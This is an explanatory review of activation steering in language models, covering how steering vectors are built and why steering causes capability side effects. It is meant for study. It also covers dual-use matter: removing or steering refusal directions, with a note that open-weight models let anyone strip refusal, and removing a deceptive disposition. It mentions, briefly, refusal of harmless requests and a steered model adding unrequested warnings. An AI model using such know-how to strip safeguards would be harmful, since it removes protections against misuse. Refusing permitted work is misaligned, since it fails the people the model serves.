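# Capability side effects of activation steering as evidence that behaviours and abilities share representations

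## Steering a model and what it disturbs

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. The model's weights, which are set during training, do not change. A researcher picks a target behaviour, such as refusing requests or flattering the user, finds a pattern in the activations that goes with it, and shifts the activations towards or away from that pattern as the model writes.

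In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) presented Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, with the opinion that people should eat only dessert at every meal. The model called this a great idea and a fun way to try new sweets when they added a pattern for sycophancy, but declined to recommend the diet when they subtracted the same pattern.

Steering often changes more than the target behaviour. A steered model may also score lower on an exam, write garbled sentences or take on a different tone. These additional changes are side effects. They are a nuisance for people who want to use steering, but some researchers have also begun to treat them as evidence about how a model is organised inside.

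### The running state

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a long list of numbers for each token. These numbers are its activations, and the model computes them afresh for every text. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that passes the list through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, set out the arithmetic of one layer, which in words is:

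new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

The attention part gathers information from other tokens in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one token at a time, transforming the information held there and often retrieving facts. Each layer reads the running total, computes an update and adds it to the total rather than replacing it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and the model decodes its final version into a prediction of the next token.

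An influential 2021 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for interpretability research, describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing, and whatever one layer writes there persists until another layer deletes it. It holds hundreds of numbers per token in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, but a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. Halfway up a 50-layer model, there are therefore about a hundred neurons below writing to the stream for each number it holds, and a hundred above reading from it. The model fits many kinds of information into this limited space by using overlapping directions. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steering at the Source* that factual knowledge, representations of space and time, and truthfulness all mix in this one stream.

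So when a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream at layer 13, it becomes part of the input to every later layer, including layers unrelated to the target behaviour. This can cause side effects, but does not have to, because two components can use separate parts of the stream and never interact.

### Finding a direction

To steer a model, a researcher first needs a vector that represents the behaviour. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes an early method that needs only two prompts, one expressing the wanted property (such as love) and one expressing its opposite (hate). The researcher runs both prompts through the model, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the second set from the first to get the steering vector.

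A single pair carries a lot of accident with it, so Panickssery and colleagues average over hundreds of pairs. Each of their pairs contains the same multiple-choice question twice, ending once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the answer that does not. The direction is then

v = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

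The question's topic and wording are the same on both sides, so they cancel out in the subtraction. This "difference of means" is now the usual method. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares it with several alternatives and adopts it because it is simpler and well supported.

Subtracting one set of activations from the other cancels only what the two sets share. If the refusing examples also happen to be shorter and more apologetic than the compliant ones, the direction will contain brevity and apology along with refusal, and steering will add all three. Some side effects may therefore come from how the direction was built and be weak evidence about the model. Panickssery and colleagues found a mild version of this problem. Their activations always separated by whether the final token was "A" or "B", whatever the behaviour. Separation by behaviour appeared only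 about a third of the way through the layers, and for refusal in the smaller Llama 2 model it appeared suddenly at layer 10. Steering had its largest effect slightly later, around layer 13.

### Adding, removing and clamping

The most common intervention adds the direction to the stream:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation of one token at the chosen layer, v is the steering direction, α is a number the researcher sets, and h′ is the edited activation that the next layer receives in place of h. A positive α steers the model towards the target behaviour, and a negative α steers it away. The steering strength is the distance the activation moves, which equals the absolute value of α times the length of v.

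The same α can therefore be a much larger push in one paper than in another, which makes values hard to compare. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, scale every direction to length one and then apply a factor that evens out differences between layers. Panickssery and colleagues equalise lengths across behaviours but not across layers, although activations generally grow steeply in later layers. Ong and colleagues also steer every token, including the user's prompt, while Panickssery and colleagues steer only the tokens after the prompt.

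A toy case helps to show how removing a direction differs from adding one. Shrink the stream to two numbers, and let h be (3, 1) and v be (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. Adding v with α = 5 gives (6, 5). To remove v instead, the researcher computes

h′ = h − (h · v)v

The dot product h · v measures how far the activation already points along v. Here it is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, and subtracting 2.6v from h leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along v. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this operation vector rejection. Other papers call it directional ablation, and *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) notes that it is applied to every token in every layer. Otherwise, a later layer could add the component back. Removal has no strength setting. The size of the change equals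 the size of the activation's existing component along v, so an activation with no such component stays the same.

The remaining method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active components among many. Each component is called a feature and has its own direction. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained one on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, with 24,576 features, 32 of them active at a time. They looked for features that were active while the model refused a request for bomb-making instructions, and tested which of these raised refusal rates when amplified. To steer with such a feature, they clamp it, which means fixing its value at a constant c. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation from the edited features, and the result goes to the model's later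 layers. They add back whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild, so that its errors are not mistaken for effects of steering.

With a linear decoder, which is the usual design, clamping comes to

h′ = h + (c − z)d

where z is the value the feature had before the edit and d is the feature's direction. It is a kind of addition whose strength varies from token to token, and when c is high it pushes hardest where the feature was silent. Suppose c is 12. On a dangerous request, where a refusal feature might already stand at 9, the activation moves by 3 units. On a sum, where the feature stands at zero, it moves by the full 12. The harmless inputs, the ones that capability tests consist of, get the bigger push.

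### Measuring what changed

Most studies of side effects draw on the same small set of measures.

| Measure | Task | What the score reports |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | Knowledge and problem-solving |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | Step-by-step calculation |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common human misconceptions | Avoidance of popular falsehoods |
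| IFEval | Prompts with explicit instructions about the answer | Instruction following |
| Perplexity | None: a model reads finished text | How hard the text is to predict |
| Judge score | None: a second language model grades finished text | Whatever the grading instructions ask for |

MMLU scores from different papers are not always comparable. O'Brien and colleagues report ordinary accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing earns 25%. Panickssery and colleagues cut each question to two options and report the average probability that the model assigns to the correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure and their unsteered model scores only 0.63, so a five-point fall matters much more than it would on the first.

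Izawa and colleagues compute perplexity by running the steered text through the same model without steering and averaging the likelihood it assigns to each token. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good writing, since text that keeps repeating itself is very easy to predict.

Judge scores are more flexible but less reliable. Ong and colleagues have one model grade every text for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. A judge from a different model family regraded a subset, and its scores correlated with the first judge's at 0.93. Panickssery and colleagues warn that GPT-4's grades can shift with the wording of the grading prompt, though the grades they checked by hand agreed well with their own. Scores also depend on what the rubric covers. The coherence score that Izawa and colleagues use, from 0 to 100, covers clarity and confusion but also hallucination (invented facts), so a fluent falsehood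 can lower the score even though its name suggests that it measures fluency.

### Garbled, wrong or merely different

Imagine that a researcher steers a model to refuse more often and then asks it for 17 times 6.

Suppose a steered model is asked for 17 times 6. If it answers "I cannot the 17 cannot cannot times", it shows coherence loss, where text becomes repetitive, garbled or illogical. If it replies in fluent English that the answer is 96, it shows capability loss, a fall in performance on tasks unrelated to the target behaviour. If it correctly answers 102 but adds a stern warning about relying on mental arithmetic that it would not have given before steering, it shows an off-target change, an unintended shift in some other behaviour while the text stays fluent.

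A benchmark score counts a garbled answer or a refusal as wrong even if the model could still do the sum, so someone has to read the answers to tell these failures from a loss of ability. Ong and colleagues avoid garbling by finding, for each direction, the widest range of strengths at which the text does not degenerate, and measuring only within it. Benchmark scores can also understate the damage. Izawa and colleagues saw MMLU scores hold nearly steady at strengths where the model's free text had already become incoherent, probably because an exam question takes one letter to answer, while a paragraph takes a hundred tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it.

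### Are the two stored together?

Suppose that steering a model towards refusal lowers its arithmetic scores, even though its text stays fluent and it refuses none of the problems. O'Brien and colleagues, who found roughly this pattern, suggest that refusal features may be "more deeply entangled" with general capabilities than researchers had supposed, meaning that the two depend on overlapping or interacting representations. The same scores are also compatible with a simpler explanation, that a change of that size to the activations might impair arithmetic whatever its direction. The description of a test can assume the first explanation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), for example, presents MMLU accuracy as a measure of whether steering "disrupts the factual knowledge representations" behind academic reasoning. MMLU accuracy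 measures only how many answers are correct, so any disruption to representations has to be inferred from it.

That inference matters a good deal for any plan to find a disposition inside a model and remove it. If a readiness to deceive, for example, is represented separately, a developer can remove it and keep everything else, but anyone able to do that could presumably also remove refusal without damaging the model. For models with public weights, that means anyone who cares to try. If deceiving instead uses the same representations as working out what other people believe, each attempt to remove it also takes away some ability, and a developer under commercial pressure has a reason to remove less.

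Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that controls refusal may not be the only place where the model represents it, so behaviour that survives the direction's removal may rely on a redundant copy. If a developer removes a direction and every benchmark score stays intact, the removal may have been precise, or it may have left most of the targeted representation in place.

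## What it means for a behaviour and a capability to be entangled

When O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal is entangled with general capabilities, they could mean at least four things, and each makes different predictions about steering. For refusal and arithmetic, the four are:

- *Overlapping directions.* The refusal direction has a non-zero dot product with directions that arithmetic uses.
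- *Correlated use.* Refusal and arithmetic tend to be active in the same texts, or one tends to be silent when the other is active.
- *Shared later computation.* The directions are orthogonal (at right angles) in the layer where a researcher steers, but later layers process them jointly.
- *Functional dependence.* Arithmetic needs the refusal variable in order to work.

### More features than dimensions

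Anyone who speaks of a refusal direction assumes that the model represents refusal as a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of this assumption, that every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. A feature here is any property of a text that the model represents, whether or not a sparse autoencoder has found it. The strong version is false, because some models place the days of the week on a circle and the numbers in two-digit addition on a spiral. Arithmetic therefore has no single direction, and an overlap with arithmetic is an overlap with some of the many directions that arithmetic draws on.

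Overlap arises because models have more features than dimensions. A stream with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 exactly orthogonal directions, but far more that are nearly orthogonal. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

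Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. It causes interference: because the directions overlap, one active feature makes others look slightly active. The network can tolerate this when features are rare, since two seldom appear together and a nonlinear step can filter out small amounts of noise. They caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. The capacity to store so many features doesn't depend on their toy networks, though. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), a layer can hold exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons, even if a linear map has to read them back.

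Two features can use all the same neurons and still have orthogonal directions. Suppose a stream has two numbers, with refusal pointing along (1, 1) and arithmetic along (1, −1). Both features change both numbers, but their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so pushing along one does not change the other. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, therefore define superposition by the dot products between directions, and also require that some decoder can still recover each feature's value.

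### How much of a push leaks

When a researcher pushes an activation along a steering direction, part of the push lands on any direction that overlaps with it:

leak = steering strength × cosine of the angle between the two directions

The cosine is the dot product of the two directions after both are scaled to length one. With a cosine of 0.1, a push of 20 units along one direction also moves the activation 2 units along the other. If the other feature has a value of 10 when active, those 2 units might make it appear weakly present in text where it doesn't belong, or they might be so small that the next layer filters them out.

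Random directions also overlap slightly. In n dimensions the typical cosine between them is about 1/√n, which is 1/64, or 0.016, for 4,096 dimensions. The same push of 20 units therefore also moves the activations about 0.3 units along a direction unrelated to the target behaviour. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total overlap among directions. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, it implies a typical overlap of at least 0.015 however the directions are arranged, which is close to the 0.016 expected by chance.

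The cosine between two directions is evidence of a special connection between a behaviour and an ability only if it is larger than random directions would produce. A cosine of 0.02 is unremarkable. A cosine of 0.1 is more than six times the typical value for random directions, and fewer than one in a billion would reach it. But a researcher who compares a refusal direction with 100,000 features should expect the closest match to have a cosine of about 0.07 even if all the features are random.

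The same arithmetic weakens claims that two things are separate. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, expect concepts that can vary independently, such as a text's language and the gender of the person it describes, to have orthogonal directions. They report evidence for this in Llama 2, based on angles measured after transforming the representation space. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this transformation makes almost all directions nearly orthogonal.

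Park and colleagues had a good reason to transform the space. The probabilities that a model assigns depend only on products between its vector for the text and its vectors for possible next words. Stretching the text vectors along some axis and shrinking the word vectors to match changes no probability, but it does change the cosines between concepts. A cosine between two steering directions therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The leak into a later component doesn't depend on that choice, because it is the product of the steering vector and that component's weights. Researchers usually compare steering directions with one another instead of measuring this leak, which may be one reason Ong and colleagues found that similarity explains at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

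The random baseline also has a weakness. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* that features cluster, so a push towards a dense region disturbs many at once. A uniformly random direction mostly misses these regions, which sets the baseline too low. Directions for unrelated behaviours would be a fairer comparison. The paper also sums the squared leaks into non-target directions, and in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model this total has a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on six benchmarks. That fits the leakage account, but a stronger push would raise the total and lower accuracy even if the leaks did no harm.

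### Active together in ordinary text

Refusals tend to be polite and rarely contain equations, but this pattern in texts doesn't by itself make the directions for refusal and politeness overlap. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that the angle between two directions and the statistical dependence between the amounts along them are separate properties. One half of the proof uses an activation drawn uniformly from the surface of a unit sphere. The axes are orthogonal, but the squares of the activation's coordinates add up to one, so a large value on one axis forces small values on the others.

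In practice, correlation between features shapes their geometry, although results from toy networks differ on how. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes networks that keep correlated features apart, because interference does the most harm when both are active. Features that never occur together can share space. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained networks to compress lists of the words in passages of text. When compression was tight or training penalised large weights, the networks gave correlated words overlapping directions, so that "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas".

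Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *The Geometry of Concepts* that groups of sparse autoencoder features that are active together in a language model also lie much closer together than chance would predict. An overlap well above chance between the representations of a behaviour and a capability may therefore reflect what tends to appear together in text, and imply little about how the model does arithmetic.

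Correlated use causes side effects mainly through the way a researcher builds the direction. For example, a refusal direction can include apology because the refusing examples are more apologetic. If correlation is the only cause, balancing the examples for apology should remove the side effect.

### Orthogonal at first, combined later

Suppose a neuron in a later layer computes max(0, a + b − 1), where a is the amount of refusal and b is some quantity the model needs for a sum. Without steering, a is 0 and b is 3, so the neuron outputs 2. Steering raises a to 5 and leaves b at 3, but the neuron now outputs 7, and every component that relies on it receives the wrong number.

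Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that orthogonal directions can interact in real models. When they removed one of two orthogonal directions, the other appeared less strongly in the activations at later layers, and the same happened with the roles swapped. They propose a condition stricter than orthogonality, called representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer under study. Both of their directions controlled refusal, so the experiment doesn't show whether refusal interacts with arithmetic.

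Joint processing can also produce lopsided side effects. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so if overlap were the only cause, whenever steering towards A raised B, steering towards B would raise A. Ong and colleagues found an exception in Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. Steering it towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The difference has to arise after the point of steering, either in later layers or in the text the model goes on to write.

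### An ability that needs the variable

A model that flags dangerous messages for a website might use the same variable for harmfulness to decide which requests to refuse and which messages to flag. If a researcher removes that variable, the model can no longer flag dangerous messages, because it has lost the information it needs to identify them.

Finding the variable in the activations during the task does not establish this kind of dependence. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, and rank "a decoder can read the feature" well below "changing the feature changes behaviour". A harmfulness signal may be readable while the model adds two numbers, yet play no part in computing the sum.

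Removing a direction separates dependence from overlap better than adding one does. Suppose the ability's feature reads 10 on a task where the target behaviour is absent, and the cosine between the two directions is 0.1. Adding 20 units of the behaviour raises the ability's reading to 12, or by 20%. Removing the behaviour's direction takes away only the 1 unit that the activation has along it, which lowers the ability's reading to 9.9, or by 1%. But if the ability depends on the behavioural variable, removal should seriously impair performance specifically on the tasks that require the variable, and restoring the variable should reverse the loss.

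### Lower scores without entanglement

A model can also score lower under steering for reasons unrelated to shared representations. For example, strong steering can push activations outside the range the model produces in ordinary use. Later layers were not trained on such activations, so the model can lose abilities that have no connection to the target behaviour.

Shi and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used sparse autoencoder features to erase concepts from image generators. The features located the concepts well, but editing at a middling strength pushed many activations outside their normal range of sizes. Between 45% and 100% of the edited activations were affected, depending on the autoencoder, and 43% to 61% of the images had visible faults, compared with 1% or 2% without editing. The researchers then used the same features only to find the affected patches, and replaced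 those patches instead of pushing them. For one method, this cut the share of faulty images from 57% to 16%. Since the features were the same both times, most of that method's damage had come from the push.

The size of a push alone can't explain the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured at steering strengths where the text stays coherent. If the harm came from pushing activations outside their usual range, a random push of the same size should do similar harm. Random directions moved their judge's scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale, while the median significant side effect of a real steering direction was 0.20 to 0.25. Size matters far more for stronger pushes.

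Scores can also fall because the behaviour conflicts with the task. Suppose steering makes a model terse. Given a word problem, it skips the intermediate steps and gets the answer wrong more often, because writing out the steps is part of how it calculates. Its representations of numbers may still be intact. Such conflicts are probably common, because a single pattern running from elaborate to terse accounts for about 64% of the variance in the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured.

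One simple check is to prompt the unsteered model to be terse. If this lowers its score as much as steering does, terseness is enough to explain the loss. Another check is to use a task with one-letter answers, since a terse model has nothing to leave out.

### What would stop a developer from removing a behaviour

If a steering vector merely overlaps with an ability's direction, the side effect on that ability can still be removed, though with more work. A developer who knows the ability's direction can subtract the steering vector's component along it. If the cosine similarity between the two is 0.1, this shortens the steering vector by only half a percent. Protecting 1,000 unrelated directions this way would shorten it by about 13%. But if the features together span the whole space, as superposition allows, no direction is orthogonal to all of them, so the developer has to choose which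 abilities to protect.

A developer can also work around correlated use. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with a classifier trained to identify people's professions from text in which gender predicted profession perfectly. On balanced data, its accuracy was 24% for the group it classified worst. An annotator examined 67 sparse autoencoder features that contributed to the classifier's output and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy for that group rose to 76%, while switching off 55 random features left it at 24%. The model's representations of gender and profession were therefore largely separable, even though the two were perfectly correlated in the training examples.

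When a behaviour and a capability share computation in later layers, it is harder to remove one without affecting the other, because the developer has to check every layer after the edit. But it may still be possible, because Wollschläger and colleagues trained refusal directions that barely affected each other. An interaction found with one direction may therefore be absent with another.

If an ability functionally depends on the variable being steered, no choice of direction can change the behaviour without affecting the ability. But it is easy to diagnose functional dependence too soon. Shi and colleagues report that, in models that interpret brain recordings, researchers could not suppress the patient's age and signs of disease independently of each other. Functional dependence would explain this, but so would heavy overlap between the two representations, or the fact that older patients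 are ill more often.

Even where the dependence is real, the developer can instead keep the variable and cut its link to the behaviour. The moderation model, for example, could still recognise dangerous messages but no longer refuse them.

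## The argument from side effects to shared machinery

Suppose a researcher steers a model towards refusal and its arithmetic score drops by ten points. To conclude that refusal and arithmetic share machinery, the researcher needs five premises:

1. The push moved the activations along the model's refusal direction.
2. That direction carries refusal and little else.
3. The model became worse at arithmetic.
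4. An equal push in an unrelated direction would not have lowered the score.
5. Getting the model to refuse by other means would not avoid the loss.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow. Each one rules out a rival explanation, and shared machinery is the best explanation only if no other rival is left.

### Whether the vector is the behaviour's

Adding a vector to an activation moves the activation along that vector, but the model may not use the same vector for refusal. Researchers usually check this by testing whether steering changes the behaviour, and whether adding a random vector instead changes it less.

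Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran this check on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination. Steering with difference-of-means vectors shifted the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

Those questions had only two possible answers, but Raj also let the models write freely on 24 prompts per behaviour and had another model rate the text from 0 to 4. Sycophancy rose from 2.29 to 2.77 when steered up and fell to 1.35 when steered down. But steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51, and steering either towards or away from hallucination raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08. If a vector makes a model pick the refusing option but doesn't make it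 refuse in its own words, a drop in arithmetic performance under that vector is weak evidence about refusal.

Many different vectors can also produce the same behaviour. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a vector that makes Alibaba's Qwen3-14B less sycophantic with 960 other directions. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the original (an angle of about 73 degrees) had 73% of its effect on average. A researcher who finds that one vector reduces a capability should therefore test others that produce the same behaviour, since the loss may come from that vector rather than from the behaviour.

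### What else the vector carries

A vector can change the target behaviour for the wrong reason. Luo and colleagues tested vectors meant to make a model keep to the truth when a user disagrees. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. Across two models and two scoring methods, the vectors raised the score for the correct answer in all four cases when the user was wrong. In three of the four, they also lowered it when the user was right, which suggests that they made the models contradict the user regardless of the facts. Any loss of factual accuracy under such a vector would therefore be evidence about contradicting people rather than about honesty.

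However, the diagnosis depended on the test. Human raters who read free text from one of the models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, found that steering raised the rate of correct facts by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and did not lower it when the user was right.

Even a small unwanted component of a steering vector can matter. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) searched for the directions to which a model's output is most sensitive. Only 1% to 5% of a typical steering vector's squared length lay along these directions, but this part caused a disproportionate share of the change in the model's next-token probabilities. Removing it leaves a vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 to the original, so two vectors can point in almost the same direction and still disturb the model to very different degrees. A direct test is to remove the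 suspect component and see whether the ability recovers while the steered behaviour remains.

### Whether the ability fell

A lower score can come from chance as well as from refused or garbled answers. Raj chose steering strengths that kept the estimated loss on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests within three percentage points, then tested the steered models on arithmetic problems from GSM8K. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points across 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction of steering.

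Only 14 of the 56 individually showed a clear fall in score. Each was tested on the same 64 problems, so a single problem changed the score by 1.6 points. The average loss is probably real, but an argument about refusal depends on a loss under refusal steering in particular, and a test of only 64 problems will often miss such a loss.

### What counts as an equal push

Controlling for the size of a push requires several random vectors of the same length, not just one. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a single random direction as a control while steering the social content of a model's output. At two strengths, the random direction lowered the measure of social content by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. With only that vector, a researcher might mistake its particular effect for the effect of any push of that size. Testing many random vectors shows how much their effects vary.

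Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore match them on the change they cause in next-token probabilities on neutral text, which they measure as a KL divergence. For small pushes,

disruption ≈ ½ × (length of push)² × sensitivity

where the sensitivity depends on the direction. If the model is four times as sensitive along the refusal direction as along a random one, pushes of equal length disrupt it four times as much in the refusal direction. To match the disruption, the random push has to be twice as long.

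Matching length tests whether distance alone explains the loss, while matching disruption tests whether steering harms arithmetic more than it harms the model's predictions in general. When matching disruption, the neutral text must contain no arithmetic, or the matching will partly cancel the difference the researcher is looking for.

Random vectors also miss the regions where a model's features cluster, so a vector for an unrelated concept is a harder test. O'Brien and colleagues used a feature for philosophy. Another control is a vector built from the refusal examples after swapping the labels within randomly chosen pairs, which keeps the examples' style and topic. But this control has a flaw. Suppose there are three pairs, and the refusing and compliant answers differ by the same vector d in each. After random swaps, the average difference is d, d/3, −d/3 or −d, so rescaling it to a standard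 length always gives the original steering vector or its exact reverse.

Even though real pairs differ from one another, a quarter of the shuffled vectors in Luo and colleagues' main experiment had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. If a shuffled vector lowers arithmetic performance as much as the refusal vector does, it may do so because it still contains much of the refusal vector.

### Reversing the push and varying its strength

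A reversed vector has exactly the same length as the original, so it avoids the problem of matching size. Suppose the model scores 60% on arithmetic without steering, 52% when steered towards refusal, and 58% when steered equally far away from it. The two steered scores average 55%, so 5 points of loss occur whichever way the researcher pushes. The remaining 3 points depend on the sign. For small pushes, this amounts to

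score = unsteered score + aα + bα²

where α is the signed strength, a gives the part that changes with the sign, and b gives the part that doesn't.

A non-zero *a* is weak evidence of entanglement by itself, because steering along almost any direction will raise a score slightly, and steering against it will lower the score, or vice versa. Researchers also have to show that *a* is larger for the refusal vector than for unrelated vectors of the same length.

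A lower score in both steering directions doesn't rule out entanglement between the behaviour and the ability. If the vector overlaps with the model's representation of a number in an arithmetic problem, shifting that number up or down will spoil the answer equally. The reversed vector would then lower the score as much as the original, which is the same pattern that general damage to the model would produce.

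Testing a range of steering strengths helps distinguish a specific link from general damage. A term like aα dominates when the push is small, while bα² dominates when it is large. A loss that grows in proportion to strength, starting from the weakest pushes, is therefore better evidence of a specific link than one that appears suddenly at high strength. Ong and colleagues fit a straight line to each prompt's scores at different strengths and use its slope as the side effect. If the strengths run equally far in both directions, a loss that is the same on both sides gives a slope of zero, so it doesn't show up in the result.

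### Asking for the behaviour instead

The remaining control is to prompt the unsteered model to refuse more readily and give it the same arithmetic test.

The argument requires that the loss also occur when the behaviour is produced by means other than steering. If the score then falls as far as it did under steering, that requirement is met, but a conflict between refusing and answering may be enough to explain the loss without shared representations.

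If the score does not drop, a conflict between the behaviour and the task cannot explain the loss. Something about editing the activations must have caused it. This supports entanglement, because one possible cause is that the steering vector overlaps with what the model uses for arithmetic. But the result also shows that the model can refuse more readily and still do arithmetic, so any entanglement can be avoided. A developer who wants the behaviour without the loss therefore has reason to look for a better vector.

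A prompt does not make the same internal change as steering, although this reasoning assumes that it does. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took responses that models wrote under an instruction and ran the same words through the model with and without that instruction. They then subtracted one set of activations from the other to isolate the prompt's effect. The effect was strong on some tokens and almost absent on others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token it edits.

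They then measured how close steering comes to the prompted state. When they steered Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, towards sycophancy by adding a vector at one layer, the activations at that layer ended up further from the prompted state than they were without steering. In later layers, the steered activations were closer to it than the unsteered ones. A prompt might therefore leave arithmetic intact because it barely affects the tokens where the model calculates, even if refusal and arithmetic overlap.

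The side effects of steering toward a behaviour also depend on how well the vector imitates the effect of a prompt for that behaviour. Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods on three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) at strengths that kept the text as coherent as prompted text. In Llama-3.2-3B, a difference-of-means vector at one layer reached an average trait score of 29 out of 100, while prompting reached 92. A vector trained to reproduce the prompt's effect reached 57 at the same layer, and 67 when its strength could vary from token to token. Trained vectors at every layer reached 96, even with a fixed strength. Much of the loss of coherence under plain steering is therefore due to the method rather than the trait.

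### Twenty-three methods and 500 concepts

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, ran most of these controls in one study. Their test suite, SteerScope, compares 23 methods on Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Nineteen of the methods edit activations, two use prompts and two retrain weights. They also used a vector with no intended meaning as a control.

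For each of 500 target concepts, a language model wrote 72 pairs of responses. The two responses in each pair answered the same instruction, one with the concept and one without it. Yang and colleagues ran most of the activation methods at 14 strengths, and a judge model scored how clearly the concept appeared in the steered text on a scale from 0 to 2.

They measured side effects in eleven ways:

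- *Language:* fluency and relevance to the instruction.
- *Abilities:* MMLU, MATH (mathematics problems, here from the easiest level), SuperGLUE (language understanding) and IFEval.
- *Safety and reliability:* TruthfulQA, two measures of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

The researchers expressed each change as a fraction of the measure's range and averaged the eleven fractions. The more resource-intensive tests covered only 50 of the concepts.

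On both models, any activation-editing method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also had a larger average side effect. The study highlights A-PSR, Heyman and Vandeputte's method for imitating a prompt at every layer. It raised concept scores by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with side effects averaging 11% and 12% of each measure's range, respectively.

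The result doesn't depend much on weighting the eleven measures equally. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them no other method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When they made the draws favour weights concentrated on a few measures, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. Some methods did beat prompting on individual measures.

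They also give separate relevance and fluency figures for 50 of the concepts. All changes below are for English instructions and are measured in points on scales from 0 to 2.

| Model | Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Tailored prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 2B | Blunt prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 2B | A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| 2B | Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
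| 2B | Random vector | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 9B | Tailored prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 9B | Blunt prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| 9B | A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 9B | Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 9B | Random vector | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

A language model wrote the tailored prompt for each concept. The blunt prompt is a fixed one-sentence instruction to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense. On the larger model, the blunt prompt reduced relevance more than A-PSR did for about the same gain, so the advantage of prompting depends on the prompt.

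On the smaller model, the difference-of-means vector lost 0.84 points of relevance for each point of concept it gained, compared with 0.12 for the tailored prompt. Mentioning the concept can't account for most of that loss, because a prompt gets the model to mention it with a much smaller drop in relevance. The comparison with prompting cannot show whether the extra loss comes from overlapping representations, from interference in later layers or from the disturbance caused by any large push to the activations.

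The loss also varies when the vector, its strength and its effect on the concept stay the same. Yang and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the smaller model, the difference-of-means vector raised the concept score by 0.31 points, as in English, but lowered the relevance score by 0.61 points instead of 0.27. If the link between the concept and the ability to stay relevant were fixed, we would expect similar losses. Steering may disrupt the model more easily in languages it handles less well.

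### How specific the losses are

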